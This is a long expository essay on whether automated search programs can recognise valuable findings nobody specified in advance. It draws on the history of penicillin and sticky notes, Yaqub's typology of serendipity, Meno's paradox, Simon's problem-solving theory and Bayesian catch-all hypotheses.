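# Serendipity in automated search: can an agent recognise valuable findings it could not have specified in advance?

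## What serendipity is, and how an automated search works

Serendipity is the discovery of something valuable that nobody was looking for. It requires an unplanned event and someone able to recognise the finding's value. The many examples in science include penicillin, X-rays, saccharin and the weak glue on Post-it notes. An automated search is a computer program, sometimes joined to a robot laboratory, that generates possible answers to a problem and keeps those that pass a test. Somebody wrote that test beforehand with a particular kind of success in mind, so it is not obvious how the search could keep a finding that nobody had in mind.

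### The parts of a search

Suppose a laboratory wants a stronger glue and gives the job to a program and a robot. The program writes a recipe, a list of ingredients and amounts. The robot mixes it, glues two metal strips together and pulls until they separate, while a gauge records the force. The program stores the recipe with its result, writes new recipes by altering the best ones it has stored, and repeats the process, perhaps ten thousand times.

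The whole loop is a search, meaning a process that generates candidates from a space of possibilities and selects which to keep or build on. The generator produces the recipes, and the evaluator rates them. Here the evaluator is a pull test and a rule that more force is better, but it could also be a formula, a model or a person. The archive is the store of past recipes. The specification is what the laboratory wrote down before it started ("the bond that takes most force to break").

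*Modelling Serendipity in a Computational Context* (Corneli, Jordanous and colleagues, 2014) retells the real case of Spencer Silver at 3M, whose task was gluing aeroplanes together. In 1968 he made an adhesive that gripped well and peeled off easily, but at first nobody was sure how to use it. Arthur Fry put it on a bookmark in 1973, and 3M launched its sticky notes in 1980. The robot laboratory could have mixed Silver's recipe, but it would then have measured a low force and discarded it. A generator that proposed more unusual recipes would not help, because the evaluator would still reject this one.

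Some searches do not have a set target such as pulling force. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a program that explores data without a research goal and uses a formal measure of surprise to choose what to explore next. People use "surprise" and three other words loosely for a promising result, but a result can fit one of these words without fitting the others.

Novelty is difference from what has been seen before, so judging it requires a stated record and a stated measure of difference. A recipe with one extra gram of hardener is new if the program compares recipes as text, but old if it compares them by strength. The record can be the search's own archive or something much larger. SciLink, the materials-research system in *Operationalizing Serendipity* (2025), checks its claims against the published scientific literature. Novelty is also easy to produce. A random combination of ingredients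 is almost certainly absent from every archive, but it would almost certainly make a useless material.

Surprise is a conflict between a result and what an observer expected, or the change of belief that the result causes. Surprise differs from novelty. The random recipe is novel, but no chemist would be surprised that it produces sludge. If the product of an old, trusted recipe suddenly held only half its usual load, that would be surprising even though the recipe isn't new.

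Interestingness is the judgement that something deserves further attention, and people make it before they know what the thing is worth. The trusted recipe that failed is interesting whether it leads to a discovery about humidity or to a loose screw in the gauge. A result can also be interesting without answering the question. In *Discovery Is Never by Chance*, André, schraefel and colleagues had people rate web search results separately for relevance and interest, and 21 percent were rated interesting but not highly relevant.

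Value is what a finding turns out to be worth to the people who use it. A standard glue has a lot of value but no novelty or surprise. Silver's glue gained most of its value only after twelve years.

That delay is the practical difficulty. A program can compute novelty immediately, and surprise too if it has some model of what to expect, but it cannot wait twelve years before choosing the next recipe. Designers therefore give it a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing they care about. The proxy may be a formula for novelty or surprise, or a judgement from a foundation model, which is a large model trained on a broad body of human-made data, such as a language model. Both kinds of proxy are subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target. A glue search rewarded for novelty will fill the archive with sludge, and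 one rewarded for the gauge reading may settle on a recipe that jams the gauge. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a survey of surprising behaviour in AI, attributes today's headline machine discoveries to careful framing of the problem and to strong checks, such as automated verifiers and physical experiments, which separate a real surprise from a fault in the data or the simulator.

### What counts as serendipity

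The English writer Horace Walpole coined the word "serendipity" in a letter of January 1754. He had read a tale about three princes of Serendip, an old name for Sri Lanka, who kept making discoveries "by accidents and sagacity, of things which they were not in quest of". Walpole's definition combines an accident, a shrewd observer, and a discovery the observer was not looking for.

The sociologist Robert K. Merton brought the term into social science in the 1940s and defined it more precisely. In his definition, which Corneli and colleagues quote, a researcher observes "an unanticipated, anomalous and strategic datum" that becomes the occasion for a new theory or for extending an old one. The datum is unanticipated because it turns up while the researcher is testing something else. It is anomalous because it conflicts with theory or established fact, and strategic because following it up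 changes the theory. In the terms used above, an anomaly is a surprise, and calling it strategic is a claim about its value that nobody can confirm when the datum is first observed.

Walpole's rule that the finder must not have been looking for the discovery excludes many famous cases. Charles Goodyear had spent a decade trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let a mixture of rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove, which gave him the vulcanised rubber he wanted. The chemist Royston Roberts used the term pseudoserendipity for cases like this, in which people find by accident what they were looking for. In private notes, Merton judged Walpole's definition too restrictive and wrote that there are degrees of serendipity.

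Yaqub (2016) worked through Merton's archive for *Serendipity*, published in the journal *Research Policy* in 2018, and sorted the cases by whether the researcher had a defined problem in mind and what kind of problem the find solved. The four resulting types are named after Walpole, Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

| Defined problem in mind? | What the find solved | Type | Example |
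|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | A different problem | Walpolian | Buchner, seeking a way to extract proteins from bacteria, found in 1897 that yeast extract without living cells still ferments sugar |
| Yes | The same problem, by an unexpected route | Mertonian | Goodyear and vulcanised rubber |
| No | A problem that already existed | Bushian | Fahlberg, studying the general properties of sugar, noticed a sweet taste on his hands in 1879 and traced it to saccharin |
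| No | A problem that arose later | Stephanian | Benedictus dropped a flask in 1903, saw that a film held the pieces together, and later heard of car accidents with flying glass |

Yaqub admits that the boundaries between the types are not sharp. A sugar import company funded Fahlberg's programme, so the work was less aimless than it looks. The classification also depends on how much of the history is considered. Goodyear's discovery at the stove looks Bushian on its own, but Mertonian once the previous ten years are included. Roy Plunkett found Teflon while looking for a refrigerant. It was too expensive for any use, so it counted as a solution waiting for a problem until the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets that would resist a corrosive gas. The glue search has a defined problem, and the type assigned to Silver's recipe would similarly depend on whether the history ended in 1968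 or 1980.

Yaqub also gives four mechanisms that produce such finds: a theory precise enough to make an oddity stand out, an observer with the right habits or instruments, an error, and a network of people who can connect the find to a use. An example of error is what the physicist Max Delbrück called "limited sloppiness", which he illustrated with experiments that irradiated bacteria with ultraviolet light. Careful workers always measured survival under the same lighting, but Kelner and Dulbecco sometimes put their plates near the window and sometimes didn't, and so found that daylight changes the result entirely. This should concern anyone who builds robot laboratories, because a robot that holds every condition constant would miss such an effect.

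Computer scientists have tended to define serendipity by the properties of an answer, not by how it was found. *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge Graphs* (2025) asks language models scientific questions, such as which drugs could treat severe acute pain, and treats an answer as serendipitous if it is relevant, novel and unexpected. These properties are convenient to measure. But since each answer has to be relevant to a question someone has already asked, Roberts would presumably have classed most of them as pseudoserendipity.

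### A model of the process, applied to penicillin

In 2013, Alison Pease and colleagues divided serendipitous discovery in creative software into a prepared mind, a trigger, a bridge and a result, and proposed judging it by chance, sagacity and value. Corneli, Pease and colleagues later refined the sequence into six phases, all of which draw on the prepared mind. The system perceives a chance event, attends to a salient detail, and becomes interested enough to shift its focus. It then explains the event, finds a bridge from the explanation to a problem it solves, and evaluates the result. They offer this model as a way to raise a program's "serendipity potential", disputing Pek van Andel's claim that nobody can programme serendipity.

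Penicillin is the usual test case, and it fits well. Blake, in *The Penicillin Myth*, gives the fullest account of the evidence.

Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, had a mind prepared by earlier work. In the early 1920s he had discovered lysozyme, a substance in tears and egg white that breaks down bacteria. His team then tested almost anything they could get for the same effect, including snail slime and the tears of animals from London Zoo.

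The trigger came in 1928. According to his published account, Fleming had set aside some plates of staphylococci, a common disease-causing bacterium, and looked at them from time to time. Mould contaminated one of the plates, a chance event familiar to bacteriologists. The important detail was that the bacterial colonies around the mould had turned transparent.

Most observers would not have shifted their focus from the bacteria to the mould. Ronald Hare, who worked in the same department, recalled that he and his colleagues glanced at the plate, took it for another of Fleming's wonders and forgot it. Noticing something and acting on it are separate abilities, and André and colleagues describe a small experiment that illustrates this. Pupils were given a search task about buying a surfboard, rigged so that one result would help with their own coursework. Nine out of ten noticed the useful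 result, but none changed task to look at it. The study may exaggerate the effect because the pupils were following instructions in a laboratory, but an automated search is also following instructions.

Fleming thought the mould released a substance that dissolves bacteria. He was only half right, because penicillin stops growing bacteria from building their cell walls and does little to colonies that have already grown. His explanation was still good enough for a bridge, and by 30 October 1928 he was growing the mould beside several disease-causing species to see which ones it stopped. The valuation took much longer and needed other people. About a decade later, Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford began turning the substance into a drug.

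Penicillin appears to score high on chance and sagacity, and about as high on value as anything in medicine, though its score for chance depends on whether the story of its discovery is true.

### What happened on the plate

In the popular story of penicillin's discovery, a spore floated in through an open window. Fleming did not say in his 1929 paper where the mould came from. Dattani (2026), in *The trouble with serendipity*, points out that Fleming first told the window story in a 1945 interview, and that colleagues testified that the window was "seldom if ever opened".

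A worse problem is that penicillin acts on growing bacteria, so it has to be on the plate before the colonies form. Margaret Jennings spread purified penicillin over grown colonies in 1944 and saw no change, and W. D. Foster got the same result in 1965 when he dropped crystals of it onto colonies. If the mould grows first, the plate looks just like Fleming's photograph, but no competent bacteriologist would sow bacteria on a plate with a large mould already on it.

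Hare took up the puzzle in 1964. He supposed that mould and bacteria had reached the plate at about the same time, that Fleming had left it out of the incubator, and that the room had been cool enough to hold back the bacteria while the mould grew. He tried this at 16 to 18 °C, and by the end of the fifth day he had a near copy of the photograph. Further trials worked as long as the temperature stayed below 20 °C for four or five days. Hare then found from weather records that a heatwave had ended on 28 July 1928, about when Fleming left on holiday, and that the temperature passed 20 °C only twice over the next nine days. The spore may have come from one floor below, where a mould researcher named La Touche worked without the hoods that keep spores out of the air. His door opened on the same staircase.

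Hare called the odds against this chain of events almost astronomical but still believed it had happened. Dattani, after reading Hare's archived notes and letters, agrees with him. A recent experiment offers some support. In *Preparation of culture plates demonstrating anti-Staphylococcus aureus activity of Penicillium sp*, Ichikawa and Ishibashi (2026) set out to make a good demonstration plate for pharmacy students. They put mould and staphylococci on the plate together, tried 20, 22 and 25 °C, and got the largest clear zone at 20 °C, with about five days of growth. They used a large lump of mould, whereas Fleming would have had a stray spore, so the experiment only loosely matches his plate. It shows that Hare's mechanism is possible, which nobody seriously disputes, but cannot show that it happened in 1928.

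Robert Root-Bernstein, a physiologist, proposed a rival account in 1989. Fleming said he found the plate on 3 September, yet the first notebook entry about the mould is the planned experiment of 30 October. Root-Bernstein suggests that Fleming routinely tested the mould as one more sample in his search for lysozyme and got a result too weak to be worth recording. He then tried it on a wider set of bacteria, including staphylococci that lysozyme does not harm, and was astonished when they failed to grow. On this account, Fleming made the famous photograph afterwards as an illustration. Blake prefers this version because it needs far less luck and requires only that Fleming and his colleagues misremembered one plate after fifteen years.

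No record from September 1928 settles which account is right. Hare's explains the photograph, and Root-Bernstein's explains the notebook. The difference matters a lot for automated search. If Hare is right, Fleming was not running a test on that plate, and the discovery depended on him looking at spoiled work and noticing something odd. If Root-Bernstein is right, Fleming routinely tested everything within reach to see whether it destroyed bacteria, and the mould passed in a way he did not expect. A machine could copy most of that testing process.

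Recent journal articles still differ on how the mould reached Fleming's plate. *Microbial Resistance Movements*, a review of drug-resistant infections, repeats the outdated story that it came through an open window, while *Alexander Fleming*, a short piece on his career, traces it to the mould laboratory downstairs and mentions the cool spell.

### How common accidental discovery is

Two published estimates of how often chance contributes to discovery are both close to a quarter, though their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. *Scientific Creativity* cites an analysis in which about 25 percent of scientific discoveries relied significantly on chance. López-Muñoz, D’Ocón and colleagues (2025), in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?*, cite a separate estimate that serendipity helped the development of 24 percent of marketed drugs.

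The stories told about serendipity are weak evidence. *Scientific Creativity* gives each combination of ideas a probability *p* that the researcher would produce it deliberately, a usefulness *u*, and a value *v* for how far prior knowledge revealed that usefulness. In this model, major serendipitous discoveries have *p* and *v* of exactly 0 and *u* close to 1, and the worked example is Fleming's discovery of penicillin. But if Fleming was testing any fungus he came across for antibacterial effects, neither *p* nor *v* was zero, and the example doesn't fit the model. Other standard cases are also doubtful. Dattani notes that Röntgen had his papers burned after his death, so the account of how he found X-rays is a hypothesis. She also notes that historians who read Pasteur's notebooks found that his assistant Émile Roux carried out the key experiments behind the chicken cholera vaccine on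 purpose. Yaqub's collection includes both discoveries as serendipity. Yaqub required only that cases be plausible, because the aim was a typology, and reports that Merton wrote himself reminders to check his anecdotes but mostly didn't manage to.

The errors can make serendipity look either rarer or more common than it is. Scientific papers leave out accidents, and a researcher may hide a lucky break for fear that it will look like incompetence. But applicants write grant proposals around what they think will win the money, so a result that departs from the proposal may have surprised nobody in the laboratory. Yaqub lists these distortions and does not claim to know which is larger.

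The number of discoveries that count as serendipitous also depends on the definition. López-Muñoz and colleagues reviewed the original publications on 20 newer antidepressants using fixed criteria, under which a drug from a rational programme aimed at a particular illness does not count as serendipitous. Eighteen of the 20 involved no serendipity. The exceptions were moclobemide, which began as a drug to lower blood fats, and esketamine, which comes from the anaesthetic ketamine. The period matters too, since the same group had found serendipity behind most of the psychiatric drugs of the 1950s. Paul Ehrlich reached Salvarsan, an early syphilis drug, at the 606th preparation of a determined search. Yaqub includes it among discoveries that people have called serendipitous, because trial and error led there by an unexpected route. Under the antidepressant criteria, it would almost certainly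 count as planned.

So a figure like 25 percent mostly measures how often people describe a discovery as an accident, under one of several definitions, and it would be a mistake to design a search around it. The claim that valuable unsought findings occur is much safer, and the best evidence for it is drug side effects rather than penicillin. Dattani expects these cases to survive scrutiny, including sildenafil, which was in trials for angina when researchers noticed that it caused erections. Researchers have to record a drug trial's target before it begins, so anyone can later compare the target with what was found. Fleming left no such record for September 1928. An automated search can keep one for every candidate if its designers store the rejected candidates as well as the accepted ones.

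## The argument that what cannot be specified cannot be recognised

The doubt about automated search is a modern form of a puzzle in Plato's dialogue *Meno*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato* dates to about 385 BC. Socrates and Meno, a visiting aristocrat, have failed to define virtue. When Socrates proposes that they keep looking, Meno asks three questions, which Haslanger's *Meno and the Paradox of Inquiry* gives in modern English: How will you look for something when you do not know at all what it is? How will you aim at it? And if you do meet it, how will you know that this is the thing you did not know?

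Socrates turns Meno's questions into a dilemma. Nobody can search for what they know, because they already have it, or for what they do not know, because they do not know what to look for. His version drops the question about recognition, which matters most for an automated search. A program can easily generate glue recipes, but it is hard to recognise which ones to keep. With that question restored, the argument runs as follows.

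1. Either you know what you are looking for or you do not.
2. If you know it, you have no need to search.
3. If you do not know it, you cannot aim a search at it, and you would not recognise it if you came across it.
4. So searching is either pointless or hopeless.

The argument works only if "know" changes meaning partway through. Step 2 is true of someone who has the answer, and step 3 is true of someone who has no idea of it. Most people who search are in neither position. A man who has lost his keys knows what they look like and which door they open, but he still has to look for them. Meno's phrase "at all" obscures this kind of partial knowledge. A note in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Meno* points out that Socrates had earlier professed to know absolutely nothing about virtue, and links that strong wording to the question of whether knowing is all or nothing. Socrates answers Meno with the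 theory that all learning is remembering. This explains recognition by supposing that the searcher had the answer all along, which is a large assumption to make to explain an ordinary search.

But a program starts with only what its designers gave it, so the argument may still hold for automated searches, though that version needs more steps.

1. An evaluator accepts a candidate only if the candidate passes its test.
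2. The test is a specification, so somebody has written it down.
3. The test stays the same from the beginning of the search to the end.
4. Whoever writes a test has thereby described every finding that passes it.
5. So a search accepts only findings that somebody described in advance.

The conclusion follows from the premises. The glue search seems to support it, since that search would have discarded Spencer Silver's weak adhesive. Premise 1 is close to a definition of what an evaluator does. The other three premises are open to challenge, and premise 4 is the weakest.

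### Polanyi, Bradie and Simon on the paradox

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that the paradox was real and that only tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, could resolve it. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of people who can ride a bicycle but cannot say how they keep their balance. On his view, a scientist with a good problem has a tacit sense of the solution that is enough to guide the search. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) also denies that there are firm rules even for verifying or refuting a proposed solution. If that were true of every problem, nobody could write down an adequate evaluator for any part of science.

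Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, replied that the paradox can be refuted without appealing to tacit knowledge. Polanyi had assumed that if you know what you are looking for, there is no problem left to solve, and Bradie gave a counterexample. Herbert Simon, an economist who also wrote some of the first problem-solving programs, agreed with Bradie. His only complaint, in *Discussion* (Simon, 1976), was that Bradie had not explained why the counterexample worked, and he set out to describe the general conditions under which Polanyi's premise fails.

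Simon (1962) had published a less formal answer years before in *The Architecture of Complexity*, which distinguishes two ways of describing a thing. A state description gives the properties that identify it, as when a circle is defined as all the points at the same distance from a given point. A process description gives the steps that produce it, such as fixing one arm of a compass and swinging the other round. People pose a problem by giving a state description of the solution, and they solve it by finding a process that produces something to match. They can therefore know exactly what would count as success without knowing how to achieve it.

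In the glue search, "the bond that takes most force to break" is a state description, and each recipe is a process description. Mixing the recipe and pulling the strips apart shows whether the two match. An agent can therefore recognise the winning recipe from the gauge reading without having known it beforehand.

On this account, a solver can start with very little. *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists what the General Problem Solver, an early program by Simon and Allen Newell, required before it could begin: operations for changing one state into another, a way to tell which operations were relevant, and either a description of the solution or a test for having reached it. A test can therefore replace a description that nobody can give.

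### A number that nobody could have named

Mathematics has the cleanest examples, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim and anyone can check it. In 1742 Christian Goldbach sent the mathematician Leonhard Euler a conjecture about primes, which are numbers divisible only by themselves and 1. In Euler's version, every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, as 100 is the sum of 3 and 97. A counterexample would be an even number greater than 2 with no such sum, and Lynch, in *Goldbach's Conjecture*, points out that a finite search can find one if it exists. Explaining Science (2019) quotes Euler as regarding the conjecture as completely certain. But he could still have checked a proposed counterexample, and if it had held up he would have had to abandon the conjecture. So it is possible to recognise something without expecting it to exist.

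In a lesser-known conjecture of 1752, Goldbach proposed that every odd number is a prime plus twice a square, counting 0 as a square and 1 as a prime. For example, 27 is 19 + 2 × 2². Euler checked the odd numbers up to 2,500 and found no exception, but in 1856 Moritz Stern found that 5,777 is one. A schoolchild with a table of primes could confirm this in an afternoon by subtracting 2 × n² from 5,777 for each n from 0 to 53 and checking that none of the 54 results is prime. The results start with 5,777 itself, which is 53 × 109, then 5,775, which is divisible by 5, and 5,769, which is divisible by 3. The last is 159, which is 3 × 53.

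Neither Goldbach nor Euler could have named 5,777, but both knew enough to recognise it. A defender of premise 4 might answer that Goldbach had described the number, as an odd number that is not a prime plus twice a square. The premise is true in that weak sense of "described", but the conclusion is then harmless, because a search that finds only what someone has described in this way can still surprise that person.

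### Why recognising is usually easier than producing

Someone who tests every odd number in turn, starting at 3, has to test 2,888 of them to reach 5,777, while someone who gets the number from Stern has to test only one. The same applies to any search by trial. If one candidate in *N* passes the test, and the generator has no information about which, it will need about *N* attempts on average, and each attempt involves making the candidate as well as testing it. Suppose that one glue recipe in 10,000 is good enough and that the robot takes five minutes to make and test each one. Finding a good recipe would then take about 35 days, while confirming one supplied by a chemist would take five minutes. A better generator narrows the gap by proposing good candidates sooner.

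The amount of computation needed to reach a finding seems to bear on what the searcher knows. It would be odd to say that Euler already knew the counterexample because a few thousand more sums would have led him to it. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues more generally against treating the amount of computation a problem needs as a merely practical matter.

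The work of finding something can also accumulate in stages. Baumgaertner and Molyneux (2025), in *The Paradox of Self-Consultation and A Theory of Epistemic Work*, start from philosophers' attempt to define knowledge. For a long time the standard definition was justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith believes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith gets the job instead and, without knowing it, also has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is justified and true, but hardly anyone would call it knowledge.

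Philosophers find it very hard to produce a definition that survives such cases, fairly hard to think up a new case, and easy to see that a case works once somebody presents it. Baumgaertner and Molyneux explain the difference by noting that each harder task repeats an easier one. A person finds a counterexample by checking possible cases one by one, and finds a good definition by searching for counterexamples many times. If each counterexample took fifty checks and a definition took ten such searches, the definition would take five hundred checks. This explains how a philosopher can publish a definition in good faith and, months later, see at once that a rival's counterexample refutes it.

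Recognising a good result can take a lot of time or computation. In chess the best move is well defined, but nobody can follow every line of play to the end of the game. Simon noted that a chess program therefore maximises an approximate score for the position, and that the move with the highest score may not be the one that wins. Chess programs have since become far stronger than any human player, and most still choose moves by an estimate of this kind. When the real test takes too much time or computation, the search has to use a proxy, and it recognises a high score on that proxy.

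### Where the test comes from

Simon's reply to the paradox assumes that the searcher has a test. His example of a problem without one is designing a house. An architect who is not copying a standard plan begins with no definite criterion for a good house and no mechanical way of applying one. The possible materials range from wood and concrete to ice and camel hides. A scale model may reveal relations between the parts that the architect could not see in the plans, and some important considerations come up late and almost by accident.

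Simon did not think that ill-structured problems need a new kind of thinking. He saw no sharp boundary between them and well-structured ones, and held that most problems become well structured only when someone prepares them for a solver. Some critics claimed that all the real work lies in this preparation. Simon replied that, if they were right, a person given several tasks of the same kind would find only the first difficult, because the preparation would then be complete. His reply is fair, but it shows only that work remains once a test exists. It does not explain how anyone arrives at the test, and Simon granted that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems.

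The same gap appears in the rediscovery experiments that Simon's *What is a Systematic Method of Scientific Discovery?* offers as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem solving. In one, four of fourteen college students rediscovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the time it takes to orbit. The students were given the figures, with no hint that they described planets, and asked to find a function that fitted them. Jupiter's distance is 5.2 times the Earth's and its year lasts 11.86 Earth years, and the cube of the first number and the square of the second are both about 141. Anyone who finds that match can see that it fits. But the experimenters had chosen which two quantities to compare and had told the students that a good fit was the goal, whereas Kepler had to decide both for himself.

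Polanyi's general argument therefore fails, because searching is not absurd and recognising 5,777 doesn't take tacit knowledge. Part of his position survives, however. In Bradie's summary, he asks how scientists recognise that something is a problem in the first place, and a ready-made test does not help with that.

### Three grades of recognition

Each reply to the argument denies a different premise. The three grades below separate cases that writers on serendipity often treat together, though this division is not an established one.

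| Grade | What happens | Premise it denies |
|---|---|---|
| New instance | An unforeseen candidate passes a test that somebody wrote in advance | 4, that writing a test describes everything that passes it |
| Unwritten standard | The finding meets a standard that the evaluator holds but nobody could write down | 2, that the test is a written specification |
| Changed standard | The finding leads the evaluator to value something it did not value before | 3, that the test stays the same throughout |

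Stern's number is a new instance. Gettier's cases show that people can apply a standard they have not written down, since readers agree that Smith lacks knowledge although they have no agreed definition of it. Baumgaertner and Molyneux mention another example, the American judge Potter Stewart, who could not define pornography but said he knew it when he saw it. They warn that calling this "recognitional knowledge" only names the puzzle. They think the information is in the person's head but takes work to extract.

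A program can apply an unwritten standard too. Suppose experienced fitters mark ten thousand photographs of glued joints as good or bad, and a program learns from them to sort new photographs. Nobody has written down what makes a joint good. The trained program is a file of numbers, so in one sense its standard is on record, but no one wrote those numbers as a description of a good joint, and a fitter who read them would learn nothing about what to look for. A language model asked to judge research ideas is a much broader case of the same thing. To deny premise 2, it is enough that nobody has put the standard in question into words, which is a weaker claim than Polanyi's that tacit knowledge can never be put into words.

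An unwritten standard is harder to check than a written one. Two people who disagree about 5,777 can redo the subtractions, but two judges who disagree about a film have no such procedure. The fitters' program may also have learned to recognise good lighting instead of the quality being judged.

The grades are less obvious in the cases that people usually cite as serendipity. Penicillin is probably a new instance, although it looks like the best candidate for a changed standard. Fleming already held the standard that the mould met, the power to destroy bacteria, and could easily have written it down. On Hare's account of the plate, Fleming's contribution was to apply that standard to spoiled work. A search with a good test can still fail at this point if it never applies the test to a valuable candidate.

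Sildenafil shows that the grade depends on what one includes in the evaluator. A program that checked only for an effect on angina would have missed the erections. Doctors already regarded impotence as worth treating, so the researchers did not need a new standard or an inexpressible one. Adding a list of known medical conditions to the trial's own test makes the finding a new instance.

Silver's adhesive is a better example of a changed standard. Corneli and colleagues describe it, along with penicillin and Velcro, as a case where the evaluation of what is interesting changed radically. The adhesive would have failed the requirement for gluing aeroplanes together in 1980 just as it would have in 1968, but by 1980 3M wanted a glue that peeled off. The sticky note also met 3M's long-standing commercial requirement that its products sell, which is compatible with a change in its standard for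 adhesives.

The borderline case is a client who looks at an architect's model, sees a courtyard she never asked for, and wants it at once. Perhaps she would always have liked a courtyard and had just never written that standard down, or perhaps seeing the model changed her standard. To tell which, somebody would have to show the model to the client as she was before she saw it.

That experiment is possible with a program. Its designers can save a copy of the evaluator before the search begins and give it the finding afterwards. If the old copy accepts the finding, the standard did not need to change. If the old copy rejects it and the current one accepts it, something in the evaluator has changed, although the designers should first check that it rates the same candidate consistently.

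### Whether anyone can programme serendipity

Pek van Andel, a Dutch researcher on serendipity, objected on different grounds, arguing that once he can plan or programme serendipity, "it cannot be called serendipity anymore". But in the passage that Corneli and colleagues quote, he conceded that he can programme a system to detect something unforeseen and alert its user, who must then observe and look for the right explanation.

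The objection confuses planning a process with planning its result. The organiser of a raffle plans for somebody to win without planning who. Similarly, a programmer can plan for a system to investigate odd results without planning what those results will be. Corneli and colleagues draw on the psychologist Dean Simonton, who calls a search blind when nobody can accurately predict which variants will prove useful. Simonton's example is BACON, a program that follows a systematic procedure with no guarantee of a solution. It has rediscovered Kepler's law and about a dozen other historical results.

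Corneli and colleagues accept that no one can guarantee a serendipitous find, and that people cannot produce one on demand either. But they claim that a suitable design can raise a system's potential for such finds. They compare this with Pasteur's remark that chance favours only prepared minds. Van Andel told them that Pasteur's manuscript says chance favours only *some* prepared minds. If anything, that wording suits their position better, since it implies that preparation improves the odds without guaranteeing a find.

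For the glue search, a better design might store every measurement from the rejected recipes, flag any joint that behaved very differently from the prediction, and compare the flagged recipes with a list of unsolved problems from the rest of the company. Nobody would have to mention bookmarks in advance. Van Andel could still reply that a system built to look for surprises is in quest of them, so its finds are not serendipitous by Walpole's definition. We can accept that, because it doesn't affect whether the search keeps Silver's recipe.

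He would have a stronger case if he asked for evidence. Corneli and colleagues assess existing systems qualitatively against their model, and they say it is still speculation that such designs will lead to more and better discoveries. Their reply establishes that programmed serendipity is not a contradiction, but not that it works.

Leaving all the judgement to people is also risky. Corneli and colleagues quote de la Maza's worry that a discovery system's greatest find might go unnoticed because no human could recognise it. The same can happen without an advanced machine, as with Silver's adhesive, which went years without a use.

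### What survives of the argument

Premise 1 still holds, because an evaluator can recognise a finding only by applying some standard that the finding meets. Meno was therefore right that a searcher who knows nothing about what they seek cannot recognise it, but he was wrong to treat everyone who lacks the answer as being in that position.

Telling an agent to investigate whatever is surprising does not avoid the requirement. Simon describes a "surprise heuristic" in which good scientists first establish the limits of a surprising phenomenon and then look for its mechanism. Hans Krebs, for instance, was surprised by how much urea appeared when he added a little ornithine to ammonia, and went on to discover the cycle by which the body makes urea. But as Simon notes, surprise depends on expectations, which depend on knowledge. Someone with no idea how much urea to expect would have had no reason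 to investigate the result.

The harder problem is that an evaluator free to revise its standard in any direction can approve whatever the search produces. A glue search that produced only weak bonds and then revised its standard to favour them would have lowered the standard without discovering anything. 3M's change of mind was different because people turned out to want the notes. Telling improvement from drift requires a further standard, and the original argument applies to that one too, since somebody may have defined it too narrowly in advance. At 3M the regress ended with customers, who could try the notes and decide whether to buy more. A program that revises its own standards has to get that further standard from its designers, its training or the people who use its results.

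## Rational belief and choice when some possibilities have not been conceived

An agent often has to form beliefs and act before it has thought of every possibility. Bayesian decision theory, the standard account of rational belief and choice, assumes that the agent's list of possibilities is complete. A Bayesian agent gives each possibility on the list a probability, revises the probabilities as evidence arrives, and chooses the action with the best average result. If a search turns up a result the agent had not foreseen, the agent's list was incomplete.

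### Why a Bayesian agent cannot learn what it never listed

A hypothesis has a prior, its probability before the evidence arrives, and a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A hypothesis that starts at zero therefore stays at zero, and the rule can't assign a probability to a hypothesis missing from the list, because it has no prior to multiply.

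In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) describe a food inspector who uses paper strips to test five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She considers two hypotheses: the kitchen is careful and each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection, or it is careless and the chance is 20 percent. All five dishes test positive. The probability of this result is one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and one in 3,125 if it is careless. If she first thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should now favour the careless kitchen by more than three million to one.

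But five positives out of five is a strange result even for a careless kitchen, and she wonders whether the strips are contaminated. Contaminated strips would turn every test positive, so that hypothesis has a likelihood of 1. If she had given it a prior of 1 percent and split the rest equally among her other hypotheses, its probability would now be about 98 percent. Because it was not on her list, Bayes' rule leaves her almost certain that the kitchen is careless, and each further positive test would make her more certain.

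### The hypothesis of "something else"

One repair is to add a hypothesis that is true exactly when every other hypothesis on the list is false. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed such a catch-all hypothesis in 1970 as a way for scientists to stay open-minded.

Statisticians had already argued about the idea in a discussion printed in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces in part. Leonard Savage held that anyone can complete a list of hypotheses by adding "something else", which will usually have a small though vague probability. George Barnard objected that the new entry is useless without a likelihood. He asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads given "something else", which nobody can state because the phrase covers both a two-headed penny and a two-tailed one.

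The missing likelihood also prevents the inspector from calculating the probability of any other hypothesis, because Bayes' rule divides by the total probability of the evidence, which includes a contribution from the catch-all. Wenmackers and Romeijn keep the unknown quantities as symbols and show that they cancel when she compares two listed hypotheses. She can still work out that a careless kitchen is three million times as probable as a careful one, but not how probable either is. Dennis Lindley accepted this in 1962, on the grounds that all probabilities are conditional on something and a new hypothesis can always be added to the list later. Barnard replied that a probability of one third on one list of hypotheses is not comparable with one third on another. A search that ranks results from different experiments would run into this problem.

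The catch-all's prior is no easier to set. Shimony thought it should not be assigned a number, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. John Earman, a philosopher of science, described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all, each receiving part of its probability, and worried that later theories would get less and less. If the catch-all starts at 0.1 and each new theory gets half of what remains, the fifth gets about 0.003, however good it is.

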